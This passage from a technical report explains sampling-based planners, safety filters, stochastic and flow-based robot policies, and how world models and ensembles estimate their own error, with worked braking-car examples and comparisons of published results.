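Schramm and colleagues approximate the cost near the current plan with a quadratic function, shaped like a smooth bowl or valley, and use it to shift and stretch the sampling distribution towards low-cost plans. The weights then depend only on the difference between the true cost and the approximation. If the approximation is good, this difference is small, so the weights are nearly equal and most samples contribute. In an example with 100 samples and a cost shaped like a narrow valley, the effective sample size was 1.1 for standard MPPI and 23.4 for the new method.

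The finite-sample algorithm was then tested on a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright, using between 2 and 1,024 samples per update and 20 random seeds. Standard MPPI converged more slowly and varied more as the number of samples fell. The guided version converged along almost the same path with 2 samples as with 1,024. But it had exact derivatives of the simulated cart's equations, so its updates relied mostly on the quadratic function rather than on the samples. The test also measured how well the algorithm optimised a single plan, not how well it controlled a moving cart.

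These savings can disappear when the derivatives are unavailable. In a task where a simulated finger pushes a ball, contact makes the cost change abruptly, so Schramm and colleagues estimated the quadratic function from 128 simulations per update, in addition to the 64 used for planning. Standard MPPI had only the 64. Each update of the guided method took about 2.1 seconds on a laptop processor, and estimating the function took two-thirds of that time. The guided planner found good solutions more consistently than standard MPPI, but the comparison doesn't show that it would do better with equal computing time, and two seconds per update is far too slow for most moving robots.

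### Keeping the samples safe

Standard MPPI usually discourages collisions by adding a large penalty to the cost function. This cannot guarantee safety, because if every sampled trajectory hits something, the weighted average simply gives the most weight to the one with the lowest cost.

*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety filter into the sampling. Before the robot moves, reachability analysis works backwards from collisions to find the unsafe set, which contains every state from which the worst disturbance within stated limits can force a collision, whatever the controller does. On a dry road with no disturbances, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle is in this set if it is less than 29.1 m away. During each rollout, the filter leaves the sampled actions alone until the simulated robot reaches the edge of the unsafe set, then substitutes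 the action that steers the robot away from the set most strongly. All the samples therefore stay safe in the model and help to find a good plan.

The average of safe plans can be unsafe. For example, averaging a plan that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right can steer a car into the obstacle. Borquez and colleagues therefore apply the filter again to the action the robot is about to carry out.

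They compared several versions on 100 simulated journeys among 40 round obstacles, with a time limit of 20 seconds. Each cell gives the share of journeys that ended in a collision, followed by the share that reached the goal:

| Method | 1,000 samples | 250 samples | 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for hitting obstacles | 50%, 49% | 69%, 31% | 89%, 11% |
| Penalty for entering the unsafe set | 7%, 72% | 27%, 58% | 36%, 43% |
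| Obstacle penalty, filter on final action only | 0%, 80% | 0%, 81% | 0%, 70% |
| Filter on samples and final action | 0%, 99% | 0%, 98% | 0%, 96% |

Filtering only the final action prevented collisions, but the car often ran out of time. Filtering the samples as well mainly improved performance, especially with few samples. 100 journeys without a collision cannot statistically rule out a true collision rate as high as about 3%, so the case for safety depends on the mathematics behind the filter. The extra filtering was fast enough for a physical model car that planned 50 times a second with 1,000 rollouts, where it raised the computing time per update from about 1.8 to 2.5 milliseconds.

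A barrier function can do a similar job without computing the full unsafe set. It is a formula h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, and the filter limits how fast h may fall as it nears zero. For the braking car, a natural choice is the gap to the obstacle minus the stopping distance:

h = gap − v²/(2μg)

Rabiee and Hoagg (2024), in *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling*, combine several such limits into one function and derive a formula for the safe action closest to the one requested. MPPI plans a sequence of requested actions, and the formula corrects each one, both in the internal model's rollouts and on the robot.

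The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are exact and contain no disturbances. The robot must start in the safe set, and its actions must be able to influence h wherever the robot would otherwise drift out of that set. The theorem also puts no limit on the strength of an action, whereas a real car can't brake harder than its tyres allow. It covers continuous motion, while the rollouts advance in short discrete steps.

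Borquez and colleagues account for limits on actions and bounded disturbances. For the model car, they allowed errors of up to 0.1 m/s in each direction of travel to cover model mismatch and poor state estimates. Their guarantee holds only if the real errors stay within these bounds. They also note that computing the unsafe set in advance takes considerable effort, which makes the method hard to use where obstacles change quickly.

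Neither filter can correct a friction value that it takes from the same faulty model as the planner. When the car is 35 m from the obstacle, the model's μ of 0.7 gives h = +5.9 m, but the true value of 0.5 gives h = −5.8 m, so a collision is already unavoidable. However many rollouts the planner samples, they would all show the car stopping in time, because they all use the same wrong value. A filter that steps in only at the last safe moment, by the model's estimate, could make the crash worse. It would let the car continue at full speed until it was 29.1 m away, and the car would then hit the obstacle at 10.7 m/s, compared with 7.5 m/s if braking started at 35 m.

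## Policies that draw each action from a probability distribution

In many learned controllers, a neural network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the controller draws one action from it. Machine-learning researchers call such a network a policy. It corresponds to π(· | x̂) in the control loop, although it often takes raw camera images instead of a state estimate. A sampling planner also uses random numbers, but it uses them to search for an action, and its answer varies less as the number of samples grows. Extra computing time does not reduce the variation in actions drawn from a policy.

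### Gaussian policies and exploration

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, the network commonly outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the controller computes

u = μ + σz

where z is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution. The training algorithm then makes actions that earned more reward than expected more probable. It needs the randomness because it can only learn about actions that the policy tries. A policy that always steered 2° left would never discover that 3° works better.

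After training, engineers often drop the noise and use u = μ. The robot then moves more smoothly, but it is no longer running the same controller that was rewarded in training. A robot that learned to walk along a ledge with noisy steps may keep further from the edge than it now needs to. A robot that relied on the noise to shake jammed parts loose may now get stuck. Engineers should therefore test the version they will deploy.

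A Gaussian distribution has one peak, so it can't represent two separate good actions. In the earlier example, a car can pass an obstacle by steering 4° left or 4° right. If drivers choose each side equally often, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 4°. If any angle within 2° of straight ahead hits the obstacle, a car that draws its angle from this Gaussian hits it 38% of the time, and a car that steers at the mean always hits it. A network trained to minimise squared error also steers straight ahead.

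### Turning noise into an action sequence

Diffusion and flow policies can represent several peaks. They usually learn from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, describe the flow version. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated action sequence a with random noise w:

a_τ = (1 − τ)a + τw

Here τ runs from 0 (the clean action) to 1 (pure noise). The network learns to predict which direction leads back to the clean action, given the mixture and the robot's observation. To act, the controller starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until τ reaches 0. The result is usually an "action chunk" covering the next second or so, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the controller generates another.

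In the obstacle example, a perfectly trained flow policy turns every starting number below zero into 4° left and every one above zero into 4° right. The policy draws the starting number at random, but the rest is a fixed calculation, so the same starting number and observation give the same action apart from rounding. Some diffusion policies also add noise at the intermediate steps.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes as input camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the red mug" and the robot's joint positions. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical design, in which a large vision-language model processes the images and text. A second network, the action expert, converts that model's output into an action chunk, often by diffusion or flow.

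### Mean, zero noise or a fixed seed

There are several ways to remove the randomness from a flow policy at deployment, and in the obstacle example they lead to different behaviour:

- Averaging many sampled actions gives 0°, the same failure as in MPPI.
- Starting from zero noise also gives 0°, because the pulls to the left and right cancel exactly at the midpoint.
- Reusing one non-zero noise value at every step sends the car past on the same side every time.
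- Fixing the seed repeats a whole series of noise values on each run. The car may pass one obstacle on the left and the next on the right, but it does the same when engineers replay the same observations.

Researchers disagree about how often real policies have separate peaks like these. According to *MARS Policy* (2026), regression policies often struggle where one observation has several valid actions, although the need to represent them varies within a task. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, dispute that this explains the success of flow policies. They compared flow and regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that need high precision. They also ran flow policies with different kinds of noise and measured the success rate:

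| Task | Zero noise | Fresh random noise | Mean of 64 sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen (several subtasks) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang (precise insertion) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Averaging would have failed badly if these policies had been choosing between distinct actions. Even where the T-shaped block could equally well go left or right, all the sampled actions went to one side. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow to computing an action in several steps, each trained with some noise. A two-step policy built on that idea, which used no randomness at deployment, performed about as well as flow.

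These results come from standard benchmarks and do not show that averaging is safe everywhere. In a simulated task with three rows of obstacles, Patil and colleagues found that one trained policy took several routes depending on its starting noise. Before using an average, engineers can sample many actions from the same critical observation and check whether the actions form separate clusters.

Patil and colleagues also searched for a single noise vector to reuse at every step. The best one they found beat fresh random noise on 46 of 51 tasks. When a real robot arm had to pick up a block, using the best vector raised the success rate from 80% to 98% over 50 attempts not used in the search. Another fixed vector succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. Fixing the noise arbitrarily to make a robot repeatable may therefore result in a vector that performs badly. In one simulated task, only 2.5% of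 200 random vectors did better than fresh noise, while in another more than half did.

### How much results vary between runs

Yang and colleagues measured the variation caused by a VLA's own noise. They tested GR00T-N1.5, an openly available Nvidia model, on a simulated task of moving objects from a cabinet to a counter. They kept the same five scenes, let the noise vary and repeated each experiment ten times with two saved versions of the model. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the standard deviation expected if every trial were independent and had the same chance of success.

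| Version | Trials per experiment | Lowest and highest success rate | Standard deviation (points) | Expected from independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 20 | 50 | 34%, 42% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Epoch 20 | 500 | 37%, 39.6% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Epoch 80 | 50 | 12%, 28% | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Epoch 80 | 500 | 19.6%, 22.6% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

With 50 trials, the same model could look more than twice as good in one experiment as in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that more trials cannot fully remove this variation, but in their data it shrinks about as fast as statistical theory predicts. The variation is smaller than independent draws would produce, probably because the robot nearly always succeeds in some scenes and nearly always fails in others.

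On physical robots, other sources of variation add to the policy's noise. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket with a low-cost arm, and scored 1,340 attempts. In 12 cases he tested the same trained network twice on the same ten ball placements. The number of successes differed between the two tests by an average of 2.0 out of 10, and the outcome changed at 40 of the 120 placements. If each attempt had succeeded independently, with a probability equal to the average success rate for its pair of tests, 44 changes would be expected. One success at a placement was therefore weak evidence that the arm would succeed there again.

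Diffusion Policy, a widely used method, was the least repeatable of the four. One of its networks scored 7 out of 10, then 2 out of 10 six days later. Cowling tested only one task, knew which policy was running and replaced the balls by hand, so his results cannot separate the policy's noise from changes in the physical set-up.

The most common type of failure in Cowling's experiments had more to do with training data than with chance. In the demonstrations, the operator took a median of 2.8 seconds to start moving. Diffusion Policy networks trained on them failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle period from the demonstrations, this happened in 15 of 150 attempts.

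Random variation matters most when researchers compare two similar rates. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) reports rates of 20.25% and 13.25% for the VLA π0.5, a 7-point difference that appeared statistically significant. A repeat with newly sampled policy noise gave 18.50% and 15.50%. Neither rate changed by more than 2.25 points, but the difference shrank to 3 points.

A fixed seed does not guarantee identical test conditions either. *Faster and Better?* (2026) found that RoboCasa, the simulator that Yang and colleagues used, can generate different scenes for the same trial in two runs with the same seed. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) reran a published model with its official seeds and got results that differed from the published ones by more than 27% on three tasks. The researchers suspect nondeterminism in the simulator.

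### Sampling several actions and choosing one

Some controllers use a policy's randomness to generate alternatives. *DiVeR* (2026) describes the usual method, best-of-N. The policy draws N action chunks for the same observation, a second network called a verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) uses eight candidates, one drawn with ordinary noise and seven with noise 1.2 times as large to make them more varied. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) ranks candidates by a measure of the model's own confidence, so it needs no separate verifier. The paper reports consistent improvements in simulation and on real robots.

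Best-of-N can fail because no candidate is good or because the verifier picks a bad one. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) proposes measuring these two causes separately. If each candidate independently has a 20% chance of success, eight candidates include at least one good one 83% of the time, but a verifier that chose at random would succeed only 20% of the time. If the policy misjudges the scene in the same way on every draw, all eight candidates may fail.

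The obstacle example also shows a weakness in how some verifiers are trained. *RoboMonkey* (2025) trains its verifier on pairs of candidate actions, preferring whichever is closer to the demonstrated action. If the demonstrator steered 4° left, driving straight into the obstacle is 4° away and steering 4° right is 8° away, so the training data rank the collision above a safe alternative. If the demonstrator steered right, the collision ranks above steering left. With equal numbers of both demonstrations, each of the three actions is preferred to each of the others half the time, so the training data give the verifier no basis for scoring the collision lower.

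*RoboMonkey* also fits a Gaussian to a few sampled movements and draws further candidates from it, which saves computing time. If the original samples were split between left and right, many of the new candidates would fall in the middle. The verifier would then have to reject those candidates, which its training may not have taught it to do.

### Fully probabilistic control

The policies above learn their distributions from rewards or demonstrations. In fully probabilistic control, which Miroslav Kárný introduced in 1996, the designer specifies a desired distribution for the whole closed loop, covering both states and actions. The method then finds the randomised controller that brings the actual distribution f as close as possible to the desired one g. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a list of possible outcomes is

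D(f‖g) = Σ f ln(f/g)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the designer wants the car to pass the obstacle on each side half the time, a controller that does so scores 0. One that always goes left scores ln 2, or about 0.69, although it is just as safe. A controller with any chance of driving straight ahead scores infinity, because g gives that outcome zero probability.

Guillen Pegueroles and Russo (2019), in *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control*, give the optimal controller as

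π(u) = π_desired(u) · exp(−ω(u)) / γ

The function ω(u) is larger for actions that would take the present and later states further from the desired distribution, and γ scales the probabilities so they sum to 1. The exponential weights resemble those in MPPI, but this controller draws one action from the distribution instead of averaging.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the randomised controller has the same mean action as the linear quadratic regulator, a deterministic controller that minimises squared errors and effort. It is stable under the same conditions, but its noise adds to the variance of the state. The deterministic controller is slightly better if only squared errors and effort matter. Randomising is optimal here because the designer has also asked for a certain spread of actions.

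Guillen Pegueroles and Russo illustrate the method with an unstable system:

x(t) = 1.27 x(t−1) + 0.04 u(t) + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.6, and the designer wants the state to stay around zero with a variance of 0.2. Over a long run, the paper's equations give an average action of about −12.2 times the present state, which shrinks any deviation to 78% of its size at each step. The noise alone exceeds the desired variance, so the state cannot follow the desired distribution, although Guillen Pegueroles and Russo say that it does. The same equations give a long-run variance of about 1.55, to which the controller's randomness contributes only about 0.001.

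Errors in the internal model have a much larger effect. If the model puts the strength of the controller's actions at 0.02 instead of the correct 0.04, the controller pushes about twice as hard, and deviations shrink to 30% of their previous size at each step. If the model puts the strength at 0.08, the controller pushes too gently, and deviations grow by about 2% at each step. Guillen Pegueroles and Russo show that a controller that is stable with the correct model stays stable if the model's errors are small enough, and describe how to compute the limits on these errors numerically.

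The paper defines safety in a similar way. A model is close enough if, at every time step, the state has a probability of less than δ of being more than M times as far from zero as it was at the start. The paper's example uses M = 3 and δ = 0.1. This definition limits the risk at each step separately, so the chance of crossing the boundary at least once in a long run may be far higher than 10%. The boundary also depends on the starting point. With a perfect model and a start at 0.5, the example system would be outside the boundary about 23% of the time in the long run. The analysis covers only linear systems with Gaussian noise, and the paper leaves out several proofs.

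Some related methods calculate a distribution over actions without drawing from it. Herzallah and Lowe (2007), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Stochastic Neuro Control*, use one neural network to predict the effect of an action and another to predict how uncertain that prediction is. They combine the two predictions into a distribution over actions and look for the most probable one. The controller can then avoid actions whose effects it cannot predict well, without behaving randomly.

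### When a random choice is the best choice

A controller that knows the current state and only has to minimise an average cost never needs to randomise. If a mixture of two actions has an average cost of 25, at least one of them has an average cost of 25 or less, and the controller can choose that one. Randomising can help against an opponent who would exploit a predictable pattern, or when a robot without memory can't tell two places apart. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that always turns left at a wall may circle forever, but turning randomly would eventually free it.

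A limit on an average can also make randomising optimal. Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a 20-minute route, where it breaks a rule on 2% of trips, or a 30-minute route, where it never does. It may break the rule on at most 1% of trips on average, so it can take the faster route with a probability of at most one half. The best policy is therefore to choose each route with equal probability, which gives an average trip of 25 minutes. If the vehicle had to make the same choice on every trip, it would have to take the 30-minute route.

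One objection is that every fast trip exceeds the limit, even though the average meets it. Someone on the fast route faces a 2% risk, which the safety of other trips does not reduce. A possible defence is that everyone faces the same 1% risk before the random choice. That may be enough for a rule about total noise or pollution, where only the sum matters, but it is less convincing for collisions.

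One option is to apply the limit to each trip, which rules out the fast route and raises the average time to 30 minutes. Another is to limit the risk of each action in each state, which stops the controller from offsetting a dangerous action with safe ones elsewhere. The designer must then set a lower limit, because ten decisions that each carry an independent 1% risk give the trip a risk of almost 10%.

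Better information may make the random choice unnecessary. Suppose the fast route breaks the rule on 4% of trips in rain and never in dry weather, and it rains on half the days. A controller that checks the weather can take the fast route on dry days and the slow route on rainy days. It still averages 25 minutes and never breaks the rule.

All these policies rely on the internal model's estimate of the risk. If the fast route breaks the rule on 4% of trips instead of the estimated 2%, the half-and-half policy breaks it on 2% of trips, twice the limit, even though its random choices work as designed.

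## Internal models and their estimates of their own error

Many internal models output an error estimate with each prediction, and planners use it to slow down, keep further from obstacles or cut a rollout short. But a model computes this estimate from the same data and assumptions as the prediction, so both can be wrong together. How far engineers can trust it depends on what is wrong with the model:

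| Error | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The model uses a friction coefficient μ of 0.7 where the true value is 0.5 |
| Wrong structure | The model uses one μ at every speed, although grip on a wet road falls as speed rises |
| Missing variable | The model has no input for water on the road |
| Distribution shift | Engineers fitted the model on summer roads, and the car is now on snow |
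| Outdated belief | The model still places a pedestrian where the camera last detected her two seconds ago |

The categories overlap, since a car with no input for water will also have the wrong μ in the rain. An outdated belief is different because it can cause harm even when the rest of the model is perfect. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it.

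### Physical equations with uncertain parameters

The simplest internal models are equations from physics, such as the formula for stopping distance. Engineers take their form from theory and fit a few parameters to measurements. The model outputs the next state, and each parameter has a range or probability distribution that represents its uncertainty. If the friction coefficient μ lies between 0.4 and 0.8, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs between 25.5 and 51.0 m to stop.

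Such a range allows for a wrong parameter if the true value lies inside it, but not for an error in the equations. Suppose engineers fit a single μ to 10,000 stops, half on dry roads where μ is 0.7 and half on wet roads where it is 0.5. The best fit is the average, 0.6, with a standard error of only 0.001, but neither kind of road has that value. A controller that used 0.6 would predict a stopping distance of 34.0 m, but the car would need 40.8 m on a wet road.

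Engineers often represent whatever a model's equations leave out as random "process noise". *Adaptive and Dynamically Constrained Process Noise Estimation for Orbit Determination* (2019) explains that spacecraft need it because nobody can model drag, the pressure of sunlight and other small forces perfectly, and because onboard computers often run simplified equations. If engineers choose the wrong amount of noise, the estimate of the spacecraft's position can be far off, and the stated error of that estimate may not match the real error.

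Process noise is also an imperfect substitute for a missing force, because such a force is rarely random. If a model omits drag that slows a spacecraft by 0.01 m/s at every step, the velocity error after 100 steps is 1 m/s. Independent random errors of the same size would typically add up to only 0.1 m/s.

### An overconfident estimate of the present state

Every prediction starts from an estimate of the present state, which has its own estimated error. The Kalman filter computes this error correctly for a linear system with correctly specified noise, but most real sensors are nonlinear. The usual remedy is the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the sensor's curve with its tangent at the current estimate and then calculates as if the tangent were exact.

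Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration*, give an example with a single unknown x and a sensor that reads

h(x) = x³/3 − x²/8 − x + 1.5383

plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The filter starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the sensor reads 0. Only an x of about −2.1 gives that reading, so the first estimate was wrong by 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. But at x = 0 the curve slopes downwards, and a straight line with that slope reaches zero at +1.54. The filter moves its estimate there and reduces the stated standard deviation to 0.01. The error has grown from 2.1 to 3.6, about 360 times the stated standard deviation.

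After such an update, the filter gives later measurements too little weight because its estimate of its own error is too small. A more precise sensor can make this worse, because the estimated error then shrinks faster than the real error.

Jiang, Shi and Moura propose recalculating the slope at the new estimate and using it to recompute the variance. In the example, this gives a variance of about 8.8, compared with 2.25 before the update, so the filter rejects the update. They tested the method with four types of filter in five simulated applications, including target tracking and battery monitoring. With precise sensors, it usually cut the estimation error by more than a factor of ten and took 10–90% more computing time. They also prove that conventional filters tend to understate their error when the sensor is nonlinear. The proof assumes that the filter's approximations are right on average,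 and individual updates can still overstate the error.

Engineers can test for overconfidence by dividing each squared error by the stated variance and averaging over many runs. For a single unknown, the average should be about 1. If errors are typically twice as large as stated, it is 4. The test requires the true state, so engineers usually run it in simulation.

Space engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. In NASA's handbook *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (2025), Carpenter and D'Souza recommend "underweighting", which gives measurements less influence than the standard formula does while the state is still very uncertain. They also recommend estimating sensor biases and allowing for unmodelled accelerations. According to the handbook, NASA flew dozens of missions in the Gemini and Apollo era and more than a hundred Space Shuttle missions without a failure that anyone attributed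 to an extended Kalman filter. Overconfidence is therefore manageable, at least where specialists analyse and tune each filter in advance.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts by assuming that similar inputs give similar outputs, and needs no formula relating the two. Engineers can fit it directly to recorded motion, or to the error left by a physical model's predictions. It outputs a mean and a variance for any input. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) cites uses in autonomous racing and on an unmanned quadrotor.

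Suppose the braking car's physical model predicts deceleration, and a Gaussian process learns a correction that depends on speed. A function k measures how strongly the corrections at two speeds are related:

k(v, v′) = s² exp(−(v − v′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the typical size of a correction before any measurements, and ℓ is the difference in speed over which corrections stay similar. After one measurement y at speed v₁, with noise of standard deviation σ, the prediction at speed v is

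mean = k(v, v₁) · y / (s² + σ²)

variance = s² − k(v, v₁)² / (s² + σ²)

Let s be 1 m/s², ℓ 5 m/s and σ 0.1 m/s². In one stop from 10 m/s on a dry road, the car decelerates by 0.2 m/s² less than the physical model predicted. The Gaussian process then gives these corrections:

| Speed | Mean correction | Stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | −0.20 m/s² | 0.10 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | −0.12 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² |
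| 20 m/s | −0.03 m/s² | 0.99 m/s² |

Far from the measurement, the correction fades and the stated uncertainty returns to its original value. This is useful under distribution shift, because the controller gets a warning when it reaches a speed the data do not cover.

As long as s, ℓ and σ stay fixed, the stated uncertainty depends on where engineers took measurements, not on the measured values y, which do not appear in the variance formula. It also does not account for conditions missing from the model's inputs, such as a wet road. At 10 m/s on a wet road, the car's deceleration is about 2 m/s² lower than the physical model predicts, but the stated standard deviation is still 0.10 because engineers took measurements near that speed. They can refit s, ℓ and σ afterwards, but only once the car has braked too late.

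Exact Gaussian processes are also slow to fit to large datasets. Fitting ten times as many measurements takes about a thousand times as long, so engineers use approximations or neural networks instead.

### Ensembles of probabilistic neural networks

An ensemble consists of several neural networks, often five, that engineers train on recorded states, actions and next states. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. The training penalises errors that are large compared with the stated variance, and also penalises needlessly large variances. The networks start from different random settings and usually receive the data in a different order, so they learn slightly different functions. If network i predicts a mean m_i and a variance s_i², the total variance is

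total variance = average of s_i² + variance of the m_i

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the usual interpretation of an ensemble's predictions, in which the average noise predicted by the members represents aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty. The review calls ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, although their advantage narrows once engineers have calibrated the individual networks.

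Suppose five networks, trained only on data from dry asphalt, predict a car's speed one second after it brakes hard from 20 m/s. Their inputs are the starting speed and a camera image, in which gravel looks different from dry asphalt but a thin film of water is invisible. Each network outputs a noise variance of 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s.

| Road | Five predictions (m/s) | Disagreement (variance) | Total standard deviation | True speed | Error of the average |
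|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 13.0, 13.1, 13.1, 13.1, 13.2 | 0.004 | 0.31 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| Gravel | 11, 13, 14, 16, 17 | 4.56 | 2.16 | 14.6 | 0.4 |
| Wet asphalt | 13.0, 13.1, 13.1, 13.1, 13.2 | 0.004 | 0.31 | 15.1 | 2.0 |

On gravel the networks' predictions vary widely, which is a useful warning even though their average happens to be close to the true value. On wet asphalt the predictions are close together, but all are wrong by more than six times the stated standard deviation. A hundred networks trained in the same way would make the same mistake, and the spread would not reveal it because it measures only how much the predictions differ from each other.

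If half the training stops had been on wet roads, every network would predict about 14.1 m/s, which is wrong on both surfaces. The networks would learn a larger noise variance, about 1.05 instead of 0.09, and their predictions would still agree. The stated range would then reflect the actual error better, but the ensemble would treat the difference between wet and dry roads as noise, even though a water sensor could resolve it.

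A shared bias can have the same effect when no variable is missing. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained an ensemble on an artificial curve that wiggles rapidly in a region with almost no noise. The networks all smoothed over the wiggles in the same way, so disagreement between them stayed low where they were wrong. The resulting errors inflated their noise estimates instead.

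Jiménez and colleagues also point out that many methods capture only the randomness of the training procedure, not how the model would change with a different dataset. A partial remedy is to train each ensemble member on its own random resample of the data, as *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) does for a model of a four-legged robot. Resampling makes the members more varied, but if the original data contain only dry stops, every resample will too.

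How much members differ also depends on the type of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that members barely disagreed on any dataset when the networks processed connected points, such as road sensors. These networks make neighbouring predictions similar, which limits how far the members can differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) concludes that developers of networks that replace engineering simulations must test whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Theory offers limited reassurance. For example, the analysis in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) assumes that some setting of the network reproduces the true probabilities exactly, so it does not cover networks with the wrong structure.

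### Checking whether a stated uncertainty is right

A model's uncertainty estimates are calibrated if its ranges contain the true value as often as stated, so 95% ranges should contain it in 95% of cases. Engineers check this on data they did not use for training. If the ranges contain the true value too rarely, engineers can widen them all by a common factor.

Widening a model's error range until it covers 95% of test cases can hide the most dangerous errors. Suppose one stop in 20 is on a wet road, and an ensemble trained only on dry roads gives a 95% range of ±0.6 m/s. The range covers 95% of the dry stops and none of the wet ones, or about 90% overall. Engineers then double it to ±1.2 m/s. The model now passes the test with 95% coverage overall, because the range covers practically all the dry stops, but it still covers almost no wet ones. Checking wet and dry stops separately would reveal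 this, but only if someone had recorded which stops were wet.

For a planner that compares rollouts, it may be enough that predictions with larger estimated uncertainty tend to have larger errors, even if the estimates are not calibrated. A model that underestimates every error tenfold can still rank the plans correctly. Calibration on average does not ensure a useful ranking, because a model that outputs the same range for every prediction can be calibrated in this sense and still give no help in choosing between plans.

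### Latent world models

Robots often have only camera images as input, and these have far too many pixels for a Gaussian process or an ordinary ensemble to predict efficiently. A latent world model compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that list will change.

A well-known example is the recurrent state-space model in Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning methods that train a policy on imagined rollouts. Engineers fit it to recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. It has four parts:

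- A representation network updates the latent state from each new image.
- A transition network predicts the next latent state from the previous one and the action, without an image.
- A decoder turns the latent state back into an image.
- A reward network predicts the reward.

Training penalises errors in the model's images and rewards, as well as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent state inferred from an image and the one predicted without it. In an imagined rollout, the transition network runs by itself and takes each prediction as the input for the next.

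The transition network outputs a probability distribution over the next latent state. This distribution is meant to represent variation in the environment. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers usually add an ensemble that predicts the next latent state and measure how much its members disagree.

Nobody specifies what the latent state must contain, so it can omit variables without any visible sign. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *World Model for Robot Learning* that video models, which predict future images directly, retain more visual detail, but that a realistic video can still show the wrong result of an action. They therefore count a video generator as a world model for robots only if it predicts how the future changes with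 the robot's actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace definitions of "world model" that range from a learned transition function to a general-purpose simulator.

### When disagreement falls as the error grows

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether an ensemble's disagreement indicates errors that build up over a long imagined rollout. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker move. They trained Dreamer five times on each task, using a different random seed and a million simulation steps each time. They tested two versions of the model, one with continuous latent variables and one with discrete ones. Each trained model had an ensemble of five networks that predicted the next latent state.

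For each trained model, the researchers treated the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each starting state, and an added decoder converted the latent states into body positions. To measure the true error, they carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions.

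The prediction error grew during imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same low level while the error kept growing. A planner that used disagreement to estimate error would therefore have rated its predictions as more reliable as they got worse. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones, so the growing error came from predicting many steps ahead without new images to correct the model.

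Berger and colleagues propose an "attractor" as the explanation, in which the transition network pulls unusual latent states towards those that were common in training. A toy model shows why this would hide the error. Suppose the true state stays at 4, training data lie around 0, and all ensemble members wrongly move the predicted state about halfway towards 0 at each step. Suppose also that their disagreement is a tenth of the predicted state's distance from 0.

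| Step | Predicted state | True state | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | 0.05 |

The imagined state is near 0, where the members have plenty of data and their predictions of what usually happens correctly agree, but the real system is in a different state. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the next step from the imagined state, so it cannot show that the imagined state is wrong.

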